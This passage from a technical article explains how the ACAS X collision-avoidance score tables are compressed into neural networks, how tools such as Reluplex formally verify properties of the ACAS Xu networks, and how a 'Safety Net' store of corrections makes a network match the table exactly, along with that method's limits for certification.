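Researchers have tried both approaches on collision avoidance, where engineers can compute the intended advice for every situation in advance. Large commercial aircraft carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots how to avoid nearby aircraft. Its planned successor is ACAS X, a family of systems that includes ACAS Xa for aircraft with pilots on board and ACAS Xu for uncrewed aircraft.

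### Advice from a table of scores

The designers of TCAS worked from particular encounter scenarios. According to the FAA, ACAS X replaced these with weighted risk models developed through machine learning. The result is still an ordinary table that scores each possible piece of advice in each situation. The aircraft looks up its situation and follows the advice with the best score.

To fill the table, engineers treat an encounter as a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to various next situations with known probabilities. Let Q(s, a) be the score for taking action a in situation s. Then

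$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here r(s, a) is an immediate penalty, large for a near-collision and small for a disruptive alert, and P is the probability that situation s′ comes next. An action therefore scores well if it is likely to leave the aircraft with good options. A computer can calculate these scores by dynamic programming, which starts from the last moments of an encounter, where little remains uncertain, and works backwards.

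*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes the table of scores for ACAS Xu's horizontal advice. The system has five options: it can report that there is no conflict, or tell the aircraft to turn left or right, either weakly (1.5 degrees per second) or strongly (3 degrees per second). Each situation is defined by seven quantities: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, both speeds, the time until the two aircraft are too close in altitude, and the previous advice. The table covers 120 million combinations of these and scores all five options for each, giving 600 million scores. At four bytes each, they take up 2.4 gigabytes.

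Dynamic programming produced hundreds of gigabytes of scores, which the designers reduced to 2.4 gigabytes by removing grid points where the scores varied smoothly. Modern computers can easily hold that much, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive. Julian and colleagues wanted a version that would run on older avionics, and estimated that anything under 120 megabytes would be small enough.

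The team first tried decision trees, which sort situations through a series of yes-or-no questions. Trees of up to 100 megabytes gave different advice from the table in more than 6% of situations. A neural network needed only 2.4 megabytes, a thousandth of the table's size. It was hard to train mainly because the best and second-best scores are often close, so a small error can change the advice. With an ordinary measure of error, the network reproduced the table's turning advice only 72–74% of the time. This rose to 90–94% when the team put a heavier penalty on errors that could change which advice scored best.

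The network did better than the table on most safety and operational measures in millions of simulated encounters. Julian and colleagues attribute this to the network's smooth output, which removed some artefacts of the grid. A disagreement with the table is therefore not always a mistake, but a regulator cannot tell from a good average result which disagreements are dangerous.

### Proving properties with Reluplex

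Engineers had previously tested collision avoidance logic in 1.5 million simulated encounters. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) considered this insufficient for a neural network, which could give bad advice between the tested points. Their tool, also called Reluplex, was an early method of formal verification for neural networks, which means trying to prove that a property holds for every input in a stated range. Reluplex searches for an input that breaks the property, and the proof succeeds if it can show that none exists.

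The team applied it to a prototype of ACAS Xu that used 45 small networks, one for each combination of five possible previous pieces of advice and nine values of the time until the aircraft are too close in altitude. Each network had 300 hidden nodes. A node adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise.

If engineers knew which of the two cases applied at every node, the network would reduce to a set of linear equations and inequalities, which the standard simplex algorithm solves quickly. But 300 nodes with two cases each have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids most of them in two ways:

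- It lets a node's output be temporarily wrong while it adjusts the other values, and examines the node's two cases separately only after repeated repairs have failed.
- It works out the range of values each node can receive. If a node computes max(0, 2x − 5) and x is between 0 and 2, the number inside is at most −1. The output is always zero, and Reluplex can ignore the other case.

After Reluplex had split about 10% of the nodes into cases, these ranges often determined which case applied to each remaining node. The table gives Reluplex's results on ten properties.

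| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| 1. If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "no conflict" stays within a fixed limit | Proved for 41 networks, out of time on 4 |
| 2. In the same conditions, "no conflict" is never the worst-scoring advice | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
| 3. If the other aircraft is just ahead and approaching, the advice is never "no conflict" | Proved for 42 |
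| 4. The same, if it is just ahead and moving away more slowly | Proved for 42 |
| 5. If it is near and approaching from the left, the advice is a strong right turn | Proved for 1 |
| 6. If it is far enough away, the advice is "no conflict" | Proved for 1 |
| 7. If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | Out of time on 1 |
| 8. If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was a weak left turn, the advice is the same again or "no conflict" | False for 1 |
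| 9. If another aircraft is near, the advice is a strong left turn even after a weak right | Proved for 1 |
| 10. If the other aircraft is far away, the advice is "no conflict" | Proved for 1 |

Property 8 is the best example of the method's usefulness. Reluplex found a specific input on which the network disagreed with the table, but this only confirmed a discrepancy that simulations had already revealed. The team planned to retrain the network.

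The 35 failures of property 2 had a different explanation. The networks tended to repeat their previous advice, even when the other aircraft was far away. The researchers decided that this was acceptable, so the property had been too strict. People still have to decide whether a network should have the properties that a verification tool checks.

The proofs also cover fewer situations than the short descriptions suggest. Property 3 applies only when the other aircraft is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, and both aircraft are flying above certain speeds. Covering every encounter would require a great many such properties.

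### Cost and later tools

Checking property 6 on a single network took about 50 hours. In the worst case, each additional node doubles the number of combinations. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which is a strong reason to expect any general method to be very slow on some networks.

Tools have improved a lot since then. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some did not finish. The ACAS Xu networks later became a standard problem set in an annual competition, with 186 checks based on the same ten properties. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers now allow 116 seconds for each check.

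The competition also includes far larger networks, such as an image classifier with 138 million adjustable numbers, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). But the properties to be verified for that classifier are only forms of local robustness around particular images. Ladner and colleagues still describe neural network verification as an open problem.

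A manufacturer would also have to show that the verification tool is reliable. In 2025 the competition's organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one computer but not on another, because the computers rounded numbers differently. The competition now includes a set of problems in which every property is false, so any tool that reports a proof there probably has a bug. An AI model wrote most of the tool that came second in 2026, over two months. Despite that result, a regulator would probably want evidence that the tool itself is reliable before accepting its proofs.

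### Storing the network's mistakes

Even perfect proofs of ten properties would leave most of the network's advice unchecked. A Safety Net instead makes the whole system agree with the table, by combining a neural network with a list of corrections:

1. Engineers take the original table as the specification and train a network to reproduce its advice at every grid point.
2. They run the finished network on every grid point and compare its advice with the table's.
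3. They store each point where the two disagree, along with the table's advice.
4. In flight, the system rounds the current situation to the nearest grid point and looks for that point in the store.
5. If the point is there, the system gives the stored advice. Otherwise it uses the network.

Let T(s) be the table's advice at grid point s, N(s) the network's, and E the set of points where they differ. The system's advice is

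$$S(s) = \begin{cases} T(s) & \text{if } s \in E \\ N(s) & \text{if } s \notin E \end{cases}$$

Outside E, N(s) equals T(s) by definition, so S(s) = T(s) at every grid point. This is true however bad the network is, although a worse network needs a larger store.

The store is a kind of output limit, since it replaces the network's output during flight. Most runtime assurance designs use monitors that estimate from measurements whether the aircraft is in danger. The store instead lists every error the network makes on the grid, so at those points it misses no errors and raises no false alarms. It also does not switch to a backup function with reduced service, because the stored advice is exactly what the full table would have given.

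It also answers the FAA's question about why a trusted backup is not the primary system. The designers would use the full table, but it does not fit on the aircraft's computer.

### The German study

In August 2026, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center published the first open-source Safety Nets for collision avoidance in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. They used two simplified public systems based on early ACAS X prototypes, HCAS for horizontal advice and VCAS for vertical advice. They varied the size and type of network to find the smallest total, and did best with three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 nodes each.

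They trained and tested each network on the same data, which would normally be a serious mistake. Here it makes sense, because the network only has to memorise a finite table. The results were:

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Corrections stored, approximately | 7,500 | 810,000 |
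| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the store | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues compare these totals with the 4,096 MiB or more that a full ACAS X table would need (a MiB is slightly more than a megabyte). On that basis, HCAS is about 860 times smaller and VCAS about 18 times smaller. Both would fit in the 512 megabytes of a recent flight management computer.

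This comparison overstates the method's savings, because the 4,096 MiB figure is for a much larger system than the ones the team compressed. A Safety Net of this design stores or computes only the winning advice at each grid point, not the scores. An engineer could store that advice in a list, with one byte per point and no network. The list would take about 2.1 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than the Safety Net in each case. Christensen and colleagues estimate that more efficient storage would reduce the VCAS total to about 20 MiB, which is smaller than the one-byte list, although engineers could also pack the list more tightly.

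So the study is good evidence that a Safety Net can reproduce a table exactly, but weak evidence that it saves memory. Compression would matter more for the real systems. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a comparable grid for the full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion points in each part of the system, compared with 53,792 in each part of HCAS. Nobody knows yet what share of such a grid a small network would get right.

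A Safety Net that discards the scores and stores only the best advice would also need another way to handle imperfect sensors and multiple aircraft. Julian and colleagues describe ACAS Xu as considering several possible positions for the other aircraft, weighting the scores by how likely each position is, and choosing the advice with the best total. It can combine scores in a similar way when several aircraft are nearby.

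### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee applies at grid points, and real encounters almost always fall between them. In HCAS, the grid's directions are nine degrees apart, so the system treats an aircraft four degrees to the left as straight ahead. At 40,000 feet away, this rounding shifts the aircraft's assumed position about 2,800 feet sideways. The Safety Net will give the table's advice for the rounded position, but someone still has to show that this advice is safe for the real position.

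An earlier version covered the space between grid points, but only for one pair of speeds and one value of the time until the aircraft are too close in altitude. Christensen and colleagues recount that in 2021, Damour and colleagues divided the possible encounters into 304,000 boxes and used formal verification, including Reluplex, to check the network's advice throughout each box. They put any box they could not verify into the store.

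HCAS also fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second, or about 118 knots, while the ACAS Xu standard covers speeds up to 600 knots. VCAS leaves out the fastest climbs and descents in the ACAS Xa standard. Christensen and colleagues say their results demonstrate a method and do not predict the size of a certified system.

The guarantee also depends on the computer running the network. If an aircraft's processor rounds differently from the workstation, the network's advice could change at a point where two outputs are nearly equal, and the store would have no correction for that change. Engineers would therefore need to repeat the comparison on the aircraft's hardware. This should be practical, since running VCAS on all 36.5 million points would take about half an hour at the speed the team measured on an ordinary processor.

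The most important limitation is that the table may be wrong, because its scores depend on assumptions about how aircraft move and how much a false alert matters compared with a collision. If the model underestimates how sharply other aircraft turn, the table may recommend a turn that comes too late. A Safety Net would reproduce that error, just as the 737 MAX's software followed unsafe requirements. Showing that the table prevents collisions requires separate evidence, such as simulated encounters, flight tests, or proofs about how an encounter develops when the aircraft follow the advice.

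### Correction as certification evidence

Within those limits, engineers compare a Safety Net with the specification at every grid point and correct every error. Christensen and colleagues argue that this directly meets EASA's objectives, which call for a numerical bound on generalisation and for checks of both the trained model and the installed one against their requirements. Tests of a network normally cannot provide a useful bound, because statistical bounds for large networks are usually too loose. EASA has not ruled on Christensen and colleagues' argument, but it seems sound as long as the ODD consists of the grid.

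This work belongs to both approaches because the comparison happens before approval and the correction happens in flight. A manufacturer could give the regulator the complete list of the network's failures, along with the mechanism that corrects them. It would then not need to argue that the network rarely fails or that a monitor would notice if it did.

This requires a trusted specification and few enough combinations of input values to check them all. Collins Aerospace's altitude adviser might qualify, because a conventional algorithm already supplies the right answers, but it could have too many combinations to check. With ten values for each input, seven inputs have 10 million combinations and 14 have 100 trillion. The helicopter weight estimator meets neither requirement, since it receives 350 numbers and no formula gives the correct weight.

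The runway camera is an even harder case, because nobody could check every possible image or list the right answer for each. Engineers could store corrections for the network's mistakes on simulated images, but these would almost never apply in flight, because the camera would have to capture exactly the same images.
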